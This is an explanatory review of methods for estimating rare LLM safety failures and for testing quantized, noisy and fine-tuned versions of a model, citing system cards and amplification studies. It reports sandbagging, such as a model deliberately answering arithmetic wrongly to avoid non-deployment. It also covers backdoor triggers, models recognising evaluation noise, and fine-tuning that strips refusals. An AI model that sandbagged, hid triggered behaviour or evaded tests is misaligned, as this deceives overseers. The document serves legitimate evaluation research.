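In the most realistic case, nobody told Mistral Large to underperform. While looking through some files, it found a note that developers wouldn't deploy the model if it did too well at arithmetic. It then solved 20 of 30 GSM8K problems, often explaining that it was answering wrongly to stay within the limit. Two noisy copies solved all 30 and didn't mention the note's incentive in their reasoning. Here too, the original's written reasoning revealed, without any noise, that it was underperforming deliberately. Tice and colleagues didn't check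 whether more samples from the original would have included correct answers to the other ten problems.

Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. The student project *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reproduced the main effect with a different model and dataset. But the post *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* reports that noise was "surprisingly ineffective" on a password-locked model. One reader of the post suggested that noise makes models more truthful because deception is more complex than telling the truth. If so, the method may work less well as models become more capable and deception gets easier for them.

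A more serious problem is that noise also helps models that aren't hiding anything. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), noise raised one sandbagging model's score by up to 25% on two benchmarks. The researchers still concluded that the method was unreliable and couldn't distinguish sandbagging from harmless underperformance, such as when a prompt fails to bring out a model's full ability. Gan and Isola raised the score of the base version of OLMo 3 7B on Countdown from 9.8% to 30.2% by adding noise and selecting from 5,000 copies. They could rule out deliberate sandbagging because the model's training data are public. Tice and colleagues used five seeds. Testing more copies will reveal more hidden ability but also raise more false alarms.

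*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tests both noise and sampling on three models trained to conceal facts that an auditor tries to discover. Adding noise to the activations of one layer didn't significantly improve the auditor's success rate. Sampling at a higher temperature improved it slightly, because less coherent answers sometimes leaked related words. These results give no reason to prefer noise, but they don't settle the matter for nearby models, because the noise was added to activations and not weights.

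Models may also detect the noise used to test them. In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed a model's activations at one sentence, and the model could identify which one. A model that recognised an evaluation this way could in principle behave differently during it, though the experiment didn't test that.

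### Local volume

If deception is fragile, a misaligned model's behaviour might change more than an honest model's under the same amount of noise. The research group EleutherAI tested this with local volume, which estimates how likely randomly chosen weights are to behave like a given model. The method moves the model's weights in random directions and measures how far they can go in each direction before the outputs reach a chosen KL divergence from the original model's. Short distances mean a small volume and fragile behaviour.

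EleutherAI tested local volume on models that other researchers had trained to be aligned or misaligned. Large random changes to the activations affected the misaligned models more, as in earlier work. Under weight noise, the misaligned models changed slightly less than the aligned ones on average, and local volume was a mediocre detector of misalignment whichever way the researchers interpreted it.

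Measuring local volume also failed to identify individual inputs on which a model was behaving unusually. Treating a small local volume as a warning sign gave an AUROC of 0.380, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and a second scoring method reached 0.572. The best activation-based method scored 0.762, on a slightly larger collection of datasets. EleutherAI dropped the line of research. How easily noise changes a model's behaviour therefore seems to be a poor indicator of whether that behaviour is dangerous.

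### What random directions leave out

Random noise explores a model's surroundings evenly, but few real changes are random, and a change aimed at a refusal margin moves it far more than random noise of the same length does. Let g again be the list of how fast the margin changes with each weight. For small noise with standard deviation σ on every weight, the margin moves by a random amount whose standard deviation is

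σ|g|

With this formula, a tester could estimate |g| from weight noise, but not from sampling. The toy refusal earlier used an invented standard deviation for the margin across neighbours. A tester could measure the real one from a few dozen noisy copies and then calculate |g|. If noise of 0.001 typically moves a margin by 0.1 logits, |g| is about 100, and a change of length 0.1 in the most effective direction could move that margin by 10 logits. The estimate holds only while the logits respond in proportion to the change, and it doesn't show whether any customer's fine-tune would go in that direction.

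Testing a model with random noise can miss how easily fine-tuning removes its refusals. *HarmRLVR* (2025) describes work by Peng and colleagues, who found that a well-aligned model stays safe under small random changes to its weights, but that its safety collapses once the changes pass a certain size. A tester who used only small random changes would conclude that the model's neighbours refuse as well as the original does. Yet in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, about 25 steps of harmful fine-tuning made small models comply with 80% of harmful requests.

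The basin is wider in some directions than in others. According to *AsFT* (2025), a model stays safe over a much longer distance along the direction of its safety training than along the direction of a harmful update. Testers can build neighbours in the harmful direction. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) builds them as part of a defence, by computing which way training on harmful answers would push the weights and moving the weights a fixed distance that way. This requires a set of harmful examples and reveals only the weaknesses those examples target.

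Noise around one checkpoint also misses the variety that comes from training a model again. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained groups of small models that shared the first part of their training and then saw the remaining data in different orders. They measured disagreement by how much better the combined prediction was than the members' average. Compared with models trained separately from the start, the share of disagreement lost was about

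0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

The formula predicts a loss of about 63% for models that separate halfway through training and about 82% for models that share the first 90% of training. Small adapters trained on one late checkpoint disagreed two to four times less than copies with all their weights trainable. A tester who uses a few adapters as a sample of nearby models will therefore underestimate how much those models vary.

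How much this matters depends on the neighbour. Like a noisy copy, a quantized copy or a customer's fine-tune shares nearly all of its training with the original, so a tester can imitate it without separately trained models. But a developer who retrains a model from scratch with the same recipe can't rely on noisy copies of the old model to show how the new one will behave.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that separately trained models disagree less as they get bigger. In the public model families they measured, disagreement fell by roughly a quarter to a third for each tenfold increase in size. Gan and Isola found more variety around larger models, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared next-token predictions on ordinary text, while Gan and Isola looked at which neighbours do best at which tasks. Two large models could agree on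 almost every word of a web page and still differ on whether to answer a particular harmful request.

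## Can a nearby model help estimate the original's rare failures?

A failure that occurs in one answer in 10,000 takes about 30,000 draws to find reliably, and several times as many to estimate its rate with any precision. A nearby model that fails half the time produces plenty of failures in a few hundred draws. If a tester can work out how likely the original was to write each of those failing answers, they can use them to estimate the original's failure rate.

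### Reweighting another model's answers

Importance sampling does this with a simple correction. As before, P(y) is the probability that the original gives answer y, and P′(y) is the probability that the neighbour does. Let h(y) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The tester draws n answers from the neighbour and estimates the original's failure rate as

q ≈ (1/n) Σ h(yᵢ) P(yᵢ) / P′(yᵢ)

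The tester weights each answer by the ratio P/P′, so a harmful answer that is a thousand times more likely under the neighbour than under the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. The tester can compute both probabilities by running the finished text through each model once.

Here is an example with three answers and invented numbers.

| Answer drawn from the neighbour | P′(y) | P(y) | Weight | Contribution |
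|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 × 10^-30 | 6 × 10^-34 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Refusal | 4 × 10^-28 | 1.2 × 10^-27 | 3 | 0 |
| Harmful | 1 × 10^-33 | 9 × 10^-37 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

The contributions average 0.0004, so the original's estimated failure rate is one in 2,500 answers. Three answers sampled from the original would almost certainly all have been refusals. Three draws are too few for a reliable estimate, but the method is right on average, provided the neighbour can give every harmful answer that the original can.

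Angell and colleagues made their less safe models by altering the original's internal activations so that it refused less. They then moved each one back towards the original by blending the two models' token probabilities and by letting the original finish answers that the less safe version had started. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings, aiming for answers that best matched the original's harmful ones. The resulting estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, and it saved the most samples on sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

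The brute-force figures are an unreliable check when harmful answers are very rare, though. With 10,000 draws and a true rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance of seeing no harmful answers, and the comparison excludes requests that produced none. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with any rate from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. For one request to Phi-4, the reweighted estimate was 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by sampling.

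### When the two models fail in different words

The ideal neighbour would give only the original's harmful answers, in the original's proportions. Every weight would then equal q, the original's failure rate, so a single draw would be enough. Real neighbours fail differently from the original. Each harmful answer adds P(y)²/P′(y) to the variance of a single draw, so the estimate becomes unstable if the neighbour hardly ever produces the original's most common failure.

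A reader's comment on *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a post by Pernice and Aranguri (2026), gives an example. Suppose the original calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while its less safe neighbour says "numbskull" often and "buffoon" almost never. Suppose those rates for the neighbour are half the time and once in 10,000 answers. About nine times in ten, a tester who draws 1,000 answers from the neighbour will see no "buffoon" and will estimate the rate of insults at 1 in a million, one-eleventh of the true rate. Otherwise the tester will usually see one "buffoon", whose weight of 0.1 makes the estimate about nine times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate over many attempts, but almost none of them is close to it.

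The same thing happens with real models. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimated how often versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write secure code still fail security tests. They made a less safe neighbour by shifting token probabilities in the opposite direction to fine-tuning until failures were common. For 12 failure rates on function-writing tasks, they also sampled the fine-tuned models directly and checked how many of those models' failing programs appeared among the neighbour's failures.

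In seven of the 12 cases, at least 90% did, and reweighting the neighbour's answers gave a rate within a factor of 1.4 of the direct count. In three cases, 12% or fewer did, and the reweighted estimates were 77 times too low, 24 times too low and 11 times too high. These figures directly measure how far two nearby models fail in the same way, but for insecure code, not refusals. They also address the reverse of the main question, since they show whether the neighbour's samples contain the target's failures.

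Two of the three bad cases came from the same task, converting a data file to another format. Fine-tuning had taught the model to load the file with a safe function. In the direct counts, every output that still failed used the safe function but didn't handle an error that the test deliberately caused. Reversing the fine-tune probably brought back the unsafe function, so the neighbour failed for a different reason than the fine-tuned model did.

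*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes this as a general limit of importance sampling. The substitute model has to cover every region where failures occur, but building such a model usually requires the knowledge that the method is supposed to provide.

### Extrapolating along a path

Pernice and Aranguri use the territory between the two models as well as the less safe model itself. They took Qwen 3 4B and a variant that refuses less, and at each token sampled from a blend of their logits:

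logits(α) = α × original + (1 − α) × variant

This is the variant at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as α rose, as long as the rate was below 50%. They could therefore measure compliance at values of α where it was common and extend the line to α = 1.

The straight line is easy to explain if one token determines whether the model refuses. The blend's margin is a weighted average of the two models' margins, so it changes by the same amount with each equal step in α. When compliance is rare, the logarithm of its rate is almost exactly the margin with its sign reversed, so it changes steadily too. The line has to flatten as compliance nears 100%, so the fit leaves those points out. A whole answer has many tokens, and Reichherzer and colleagues note that a straight line for each token doesn't guarantee one for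 the answer.

Suppose a tester draws 100 rollouts at each of three points and gets these results (the numbers are invented).

| α | Compliant rollouts out of 100 | log₁₀ of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32 | −0.49 |
| 0.5 | 10 | −1.00 |
| 0.6 | 3 | −1.52 |

The best-fitting line for the base-10 logarithm of the compliance rate falls by 0.51 for each 0.1 increase in α. It passes through −1.01 at α = 0.5 and reaches −3.58 at α = 1, a compliance rate of about 1 in 3,800. The tester used 300 rollouts, while finding even one compliance in the original would probably take about 11,000.

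The estimate depends heavily on the last point. It would have been about 1 in 900 if 5 rollouts there had happened to comply, and about 1 in 85,000 if only 1 had. Pernice and Aranguri reduce this dependence by measuring in steps of 0.05 until they reach a point where no rollouts comply.

In their headline comparison, extrapolation sorted harmful requests as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many rollouts. The original had refused each request in all of 100 rollouts, and the task was to separate the requests it complied with at least once in 100,000 rollouts from those it never did. This doesn't show how accurate the estimated rates are, because a method can rank requests well and still get every rate wrong by a factor of ten. Extrapolation also beat importance sampling, but they ran importance sampling with samples drawn straight from the variant, without the blending and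 tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

Reichherzer and colleagues did check the rates, using a refinement that needs only one point on the path. The token probabilities of each failing answer show how fast that answer would become rarer as α moves towards the target model. Averaged over all the failures, this gives the slope of the line, so a single batch of 1,024 answers supplies both a point and a direction. A separate scan chooses where on the path to take the batch, using the KL divergence from one of the models, and needs no judge. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. On the 32 rates where they could compare the two approaches with equal numbers of labelled answers, the typical error was a factor of 1.35, against 2.11 for a line through four points. (All 41 were cases where direct sampling had found at least five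 failures, so they say little about still rarer ones.)

Extrapolation also did better where the two models failed with different programs. In the three cases where reweighting failed, two of the extrapolated estimates were within a factor of 1.4 and the third was eight times too low. But extrapolation can still go wrong when the models fail in different ways. In the insult example, "numbskull" accounts for nearly all the insults along most of the path, so extrapolation gives an estimate of 1 in a million and misses the "buffoons" that become more common near the original. Where failures took only one form, as in single-line code completions, carefully tuned reweighting was slightly more accurate but needed about four times as many labelled answers.

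### Amplifying the difference

Model diff amplification, which Goodfire's Aranguri and McGrath introduced in 2025, goes past the end of the path. It compares a model before and after some training and exaggerates the change:

amplified logits = after + α (after − before)

Suppose a fine-tune reduces refusal's lead over compliance from 10 logits to 9. The compliance rate rises from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 8,100, which a tester would struggle to notice. With α = 5, the lead falls to 9 − 5 = 4 logits, and the amplified model complies in about 1 in 56 answers.

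In the experiment with 5% bad medical advice, amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate of harmful answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. Another test used a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, amplification raised the phrase's frequency from about 1 answer in 5,000 to 1 in 50, so a tester could discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. It helped that the model was imperfectly trained, since a perfectly trained one would never have used the phrase without the trigger.

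After 5% of OLMo's reinforcement learning run, when ordinary sampling still found nothing, the amplified version complied with the birthday request in 1 of 25 rollouts. Aranguri and McGrath used α = 20, which multiplies the change in logits since the start of training by 21. If training moved the logits at a steady pace, that would be slightly more than the change over the whole run. The amplified rate was about four times the finished model's rate of roughly 1 in 100. Amplification therefore revealed a failure that the finished model also showed, long before ordinary sampling could, but one prompt isn't enough to show whether it can forecast training in general.

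The amplified rate is the failure rate of a model that nobody will run. In the two-token example, raising α from 5 to 6 would increase compliance from 1.8% to 4.7%, although the fine-tuned model hasn't changed. Too large an α also makes the text incoherent. Aranguri and McGrath therefore present amplification as a way to find unwanted behaviour, not to measure how common it is. Even the behaviour it finds needs checking, since one of the answers that their judge labelled harmful advised the user to try building a friendship with her husband before leaving him. Reichherzer and colleagues' method does estimate how common failures are, by amplifying them in the same way and then working back to the real model's rate.

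### Estimating without a less safe model

Wu and Hilton (2024) started this line of research with a much narrower problem. They asked how often random inputs would make a small language model choose one particular token under greedy decoding. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of their work there, describes tests on tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling over the inputs worked better than activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations and estimates the token's rate from the tail of that distribution.

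ARC still prefers to work on the second approach, because some failures are too hard to find by searching. For example, if a model computes a secure cryptographic hash of its input, researchers can't find an input that produces a chosen hash, but they can estimate that hash's probability by treating the output as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark and found that importance sampling over inputs often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had used the true rates to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, which a real tester couldn't do. Parulekar and Liu's own method works through the activations in stages, each time keeping those closest to producing the token. Its estimates were more scattered than those of ARC's main activation method but less biased, since ARC's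 tended to be too high. ARC's method could still score better when underestimates were penalized heavily, and a safety tester might reasonably prefer estimates that are too high to ones that are too low.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to complete answers and needs no second model. The researchers cut a text at a random point, have the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version so that unusual texts accumulate. They then correct for this selection. They demonstrated the method on a tiny story-writing model, looking for stories that are hard to read. Readability changes gradually, so the search can move toward such stories in small steps. A judge that only labels answers "refusal" or "compliance" would provide much less guidance.

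### What a straight line says about coverage

A straight line from a less safe model to the original suggests that the original also produces the less safe model's failure, but rarely. The slope determines whether sampling could find it. In the invented example, about 11,000 samples from the original would probably include a compliance. If the line were twice as steep from α = 0.5 onwards, the original's rate would be about 1 in 1.4 million, and a tester would need over 4 million samples. The original refused some of Pernice and Aranguri's requests in all 100,000 samples, so a tester could take that many and still miss failures that are common in the variant.

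A developer could therefore use the slope to answer the main question for a particular neighbour. If a 4-bit copy complies with a request half the time, the developer could measure compliance along the path from the copy to the original and estimate how many samples of the original would have been needed to see it comply. None of these studies did this with a quantized copy or a customer's fine-tune. They used models that someone had deliberately made less safe, or reversals of a known fine-tune.

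The approach also requires a neighbour that already has the failure. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that blending two models' logits can't recover a kind of answer that both models are very unlikely to give. Measuring the path to a variant that refuses less would therefore reveal little about a failure that appears only after training on insecure code. Schwarzer and Niekum found a similar weakness in Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst query. The forecasts are usually too high, but they can be too low when the test set misses a rare and severe type of failure.

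Importance sampling can also use the original's answers to estimate a neighbour's failure rate. Someone who has stored thousands of these answers could run them through the neighbour and compute P′(y)/P(y) for each, without generating or judging any new text. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule of about exp(K) draws, this should work well for serving noise, where K was about 0.2 nats. For a 4-bit copy, Lu and Ni measured 29.7 nats, which would require about 8 trillion draws, though harmless differences in wording may inflate that figure. If the stored answers contain no failures, the estimate will be zero however often the neighbour fails.

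## Should safety evaluations test several versions of a model, and how?

A developer can run a 4-bit copy or a customer's fine-tune and count its failures instead of inferring its behavior from the original model's samples. Developers describe some of their current practice in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to report its test results.

### What developers test now

Training produces many checkpoints, and a result from an early one may not hold for the model that users get. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026), Anthropic says it tested the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. The two products have the same weights. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards against misuse, while vetted organisations can use Mythos, which has some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic notes which of the two it used in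 each test. Its outside testers may get other versions, with or without the training that teaches the model to refuse.

That general account of the tested version covers the snapshot and the safeguards but not the number of bits or the kernels, so a reader can't tell from it whether the tests used the same arithmetic as the product. The same release can also run in more than one way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the 9 November announcement of their successors, offers a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price per input token. If fast mode uses different kernels or fewer bits, its customers are running a nearby model.

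OpenAI has had two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in use under the same names. When it updated the models in ChatGPT on 6 August, users of Codex, its coding tool, stayed on the July versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, reports separate tests of the August release and a separate decision to keep its risk level the same. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, where most use happens, and the capability tests at the highest. Some paying users can raise the reasoning setting with a slider, which gives them the same weights but a different distribution of behaviour from the one the safety tests measured.

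The same card compares three successive versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. The figures are the share of safe answers on prompts that OpenAI chose because earlier models handled them badly, so they don't estimate failure rates in ordinary use.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Self-harm, in long simulated conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% |
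| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9% | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Hate | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.5% |

A customer who relied on the first column would have had the wrong figure for gore within weeks. Most, but not all, of the changes were improvements. The fall on hate may mean little, because the scores are consistent with a test of only 57 prompts, in which case the fall amounts to two answers. Product updates like these are probably much larger changes than rounding or a light fine-tune, so the table is better evidence of how quickly a result goes out of date than of how much similar versions vary.

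Old results are also hard to match to specific versions of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. Two cards can therefore give different scores for the same model name, because the scores come from different weights. On 22 September, OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a health test after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation.

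OpenAI publishes new results when it announces an update. Its *Deployment safety* page lists separate documents for GPT-6.1 Terra and for the October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. This works for changes that have a name and a date, but a developer may introduce a new kernel or a lower-precision number format without either.

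The companies' own rules mostly concern releases and levels of risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to regular tests against thresholds for catastrophic harm. Anthropic also gives outside evaluators different iterations of the model under a second framework, which is for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI added alignment tests for Astra that a model has to pass before staff can use it widely, which moves some testing ahead of the public release.

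### The deployed version or a spread of neighbours

There is a strong case for prioritizing tests of the exact deployed version. Its failures are the ones users will meet, and a developer that tests it directly doesn't have to argue that tests of other versions cover it. Such a test also catches faults in the surrounding software that no amount of sampling in a research set-up would show. The surrounding software can also make a model's answers safer. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, and Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat product's system prompt improved the answers. A business that connects to the model directly, with its own system prompt, may not get that benefit.

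One reason to test several versions of a model is that the deployed version changes: the host changes servers, the developer ships an update, and customers train their own copies. Another is that results from a single version can mislead people about a training method. Fraser and colleagues made 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, and on average the Llama ones complied more at temperature 0.7 than at 0. But the ranges across random seeds overlapped so much that researchers who had trained only one model could have concluded the opposite. A developer who compares two kinds of safety training with one run of each has the same problem.

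Which versions to test depends on the claim the evaluation has to support. Testing the deployed version is enough to show that a service refuses the tested requests today. If the claim is that the model keeps refusing after customers adapt it, the tester has to test adapted models, however many samples they have from the original.

Testers cannot test every possible version of a model, but they can define a population of versions and test a random sample. The 3/n rule then applies to versions as well as to answers. If a developer fine-tunes 60 copies on data like its customers' and none fails a safety threshold, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such fine-tunes would fail. This result covers only the population sampled, so it does not extend to fine-tunes by people who set out to remove refusals.

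To prepare for people who might remove a model's safeguards, a developer can test the worst version directly instead of searching for it among similar versions. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep a "helpful-only" version of their models, which lacks the usual safeguards. OpenAI reports that version's scores for some of the most dangerous biology tasks, because it has trained the released version to refuse many of them. Anthropic tested its own helpful-only version on automated influence campaigns, and it scored within the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. A test like this shows roughly how much harm a copy could do without its refusals, but not how easily they can be removed or whether some ordinary fine-tuning would make the model misbehave in a new way.

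Testing several versions is harder when the weights are open, because the developer can't know which versions people will run and can't withdraw a bad one. It can still guess the popular ones. People will run a small open model as 4-bit GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ copies, so the developer can test those before release. It could also publish its safety prompts, its judge and the original model's results on each prompt, so that anyone who makes a new copy can repeat the test and compare. The developer should assume that somebody will succeed in deliberately removing the model's refusals, and base its release decision on the helpful-only version's results.

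### What 10,000 rollouts can buy

Cost is the other common objection, and the mathematics partly answers it. Suppose a tester draws m versions at random from a population of neighbours, takes n rollouts from each on the same prompt, and averages the failure rate over all of them. With the split of variance introduced earlier, the variance of that average is

B/m + W/(mn)

where B is the between-version variance and W is the within-version variance. More rollouts from the same versions shrink only the second term.

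For an illustration, let the neighbours' failure rates average 5%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. B is then 0.0009 and W is 0.0466. The standard deviation is invented, but fine-tunes can vary that much. The widest gap between random seeds that Fraser and colleagues found is roughly what a standard deviation of 4 points would produce across five copies, including sampling noise. (Those models failed far more often than 5% of the time, so the comparison is loose.)

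| Plan | B/m | W/(mn) | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 version, 10,000 rollouts | 0.0009 | 0.0000047 | 3.0 points |
| 10 versions, 1,000 rollouts each | 0.00009 | 0.0000047 | 1.0 point |
| 100 versions, 100 rollouts each | 0.000009 | 0.0000047 | 0.4 points |

All three plans use 10,000 rollouts. With one version, nearly all the error comes from which version the tester happened to pick, so a million more rollouts would barely reduce it. If W is the variance within a version and B is the variance between versions, the two sources contribute equally to the error at W/B rollouts per version, which is about 52 here. Beyond a few hundred rollouts per version, adding more reduces the error very little.

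Splitting rollouts among neighbouring versions of a model is worthwhile only when the versions' failure rates differ appreciably and somebody will run those versions. If serving noise makes the failure rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, the error from 10,000 rollouts is 0.24 points with one version and 0.22 with ten, so a tester might as well sample one. A developer that cares only about the version it serves should use all 10,000 rollouts on that version, which would measure a 5% failure rate to within about 0.2 points.

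Preparing a version costs something too. Rounding a model is cheap, while fine-tuning one and loading it on a server can cost as much as many rollouts. If each version costs as much to prepare as c rollouts, the best number of rollouts per version is

n = √(cW/B)

If the fixed cost per version, c, equals that of 1,000 rollouts, the best number of rollouts per version is about 230. Testing nine versions with 230 rollouts each then costs about the same as testing one version with 10,000, but reduces the error from 3.0 points to 1.1. Testing several versions with fewer rollouts each is therefore better even when the cost per version is high.

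An average across versions can hide one that fails far more often than the rest. If nine versions fail 1% of the time and the tenth fails 41% of the time, the average is 5%, the same as if all ten failed 5% of the time. With 1,000 rollouts each, the tenth version would have about 410 failures and the others about 10 each, so the difference would be obvious in the separate results. Testers should therefore always report the worst version's failure rate alongside the average.

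Ten versions are too few to find a kind of failure that affects one in 100 nearby versions, since about nine times in ten the sample won't include an affected version. By the 3/q rule, finding one reliably takes about 300 versions. Each version can be tested with far fewer than 1,000 rollouts if the failure is severe. In 33 rollouts, a version that fails 41% of the time would fail about 13 times, while a normal version would usually fail once or not at all. The same 10,000 rollouts can therefore screen 300 versions for severe failures. Making 300 versions is realistic for copies with random noise in the weights, but not for full fine-tunes.

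This screening also works only when the bad version fails often. If it complies once in 1,000 tries, 33 rollouts will nearly always miss the failure. The tester then has to choose between testing many versions and detecting rare failures, or find a way to make the failures more common.

### A practical order

A developer with a limited budget should first test the model at the precision it serves. Rounding to 4 bits changes far more answers than restarts and kernels do, and the served precision affects every user. This test can add almost no expense if the developer runs its main evaluation on the served copy instead of the checkpoint from training. Hosts that offer several precisions need to test each one.

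If customers can fine-tune the model, their fine-tunes are the next versions to test. A provider that hosts these fine-tunes can test each one before serving it, so it is again testing the version it deploys. To learn in advance how customers' fine-tuning is likely to change the model, the provider can fine-tune copies on a few ordinary datasets, with several random seeds for each.

Developers can test changes to batching and kernels last, since their effects on refusals have been small and sampling should catch most of them. This test can also be targeted, like Kadadekar's rerun of the cases whose scores had changed before. A developer could choose the cases by sampling the original model at temperature 1 and keeping the prompts it refuses only some of the time. Developers should test long agent runs separately in the real serving system, because small differences add up over a long run.

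At every step, the tester should give both versions the same prompts. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful requests, 30 flip from refusal to compliance and 10 flip the other way. Compliance has risen by 2 points. With b flips in one direction and c in the other on N prompts, the standard error of that change is about

√(b + c)/N

or 0.6 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be chance. If the tester had used a different random set of 1,000 requests for each version, and the models complied with about a fifth of them, the standard error would be about 1.8 points and the same rise would look like noise. A second run of the original on the same prompts gives the baseline.

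The test should also include ordinary questions. If a version's answers to science questions change as often as its refusals do, it is probably less stable in general, and its safety training may have no special weakness. Kadadekar needed this control to correct the early impression that batching affects refusals more than other answers. Kadadekar also included harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. Without them, a damaged copy that refuses everything would look like the safest version.

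Kadadekar recommends reporting rare changes in safety labels separately from the overall result, because a test can find no average effect and still find several prompts that get unsafe answers under a particular set-up. Someone should read those answers before the developer acts on them, since many label changes are scoring errors.

Test results can still differ from what happens in real use. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe answers 90.1% of the time, significantly less often than the model it replaced (96.7%). When OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it saw no such increase in unsafe answers. It released the model and said it would keep investigating the difference. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so each result may be accurate for the kind of conversation it measured.

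### Agents that look for differences

Paired prompts can show only differences that somebody thought to ask about. To find others, Google DeepMind has tried using an auditing agent, a language model that questions two other models and reports how they differ. The agent writes its own prompts, gets up to five answers at a time from each model, and has at most ten turns to form a hypothesis and check it. The researchers instructed it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to be wary of small samples. They ran it 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

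On real pairs of Gemini models, it found differences that held up when the researchers spot-checked them. Several concerned safety. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite always refused unsafe requests with a stock phrase, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only when the user mentioned self-harm. Other differences were oddities that no safety test would have covered. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and kept naming them Elias Thorne. All of these pairs are successive releases, which differ much more than a checkpoint and its quantized copy.

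The agent rarely reported a difference between two identical models, which is important for a tool meant to compare very similar ones. The researchers then planted differences by giving one model a hidden instruction that applied only to certain prompts, such as replying in French whenever the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent often worked out at least part of the rule, but it was better at noticing what had changed than at working out which prompts triggered the change. Finding the trigger can be the hard part of a safety evaluation, as with the models that seemed aligned until a system prompt set up a coding task.

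Comparing two models also worked better than studying one. Google DeepMind planted subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer or a different indentation in Python code, and tested an agent that could see both the original and altered models against a nearly identical agent that could see only the altered one. The agent with both models scored higher in almost every case. In one run, it spotted the changed indentation, while the single-model agent reported that the model named nearly every cat and dog Barnaby, which was probably true but unrelated to the change. A tester who samples only one version has the same difficulty, because the samples don't show which of the model's many habits are new.

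The agent did less well with a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume its user is a woman. It compared this version with the original and never found that assumption. It reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, plainer answers and no longer pointed out that it was an AI in safety-critical conversations. Google DeepMind blames the fine-tune, whose side effects were more noticeable than its intended effect. But a customer's fine-tune is likely to have noticeable side effects too, and these could keep the agent from reporting a dangerous change.

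Five answers at a time are also too few to catch rare failures. If one version complies with a request 5% of the time and the other never does, five answers from the first will include a compliance less than a quarter of the time. If it complies 1% of the time, they will include one about 5% of the time. A developer could address this by letting the agent question an amplified model like the one Goodfire built, which exaggerates the effects of a fine-tune. The agent would be more likely to notice a rare change, and the developer could then run each prompt it found a few thousand times on both real versions to measure how often they fail.
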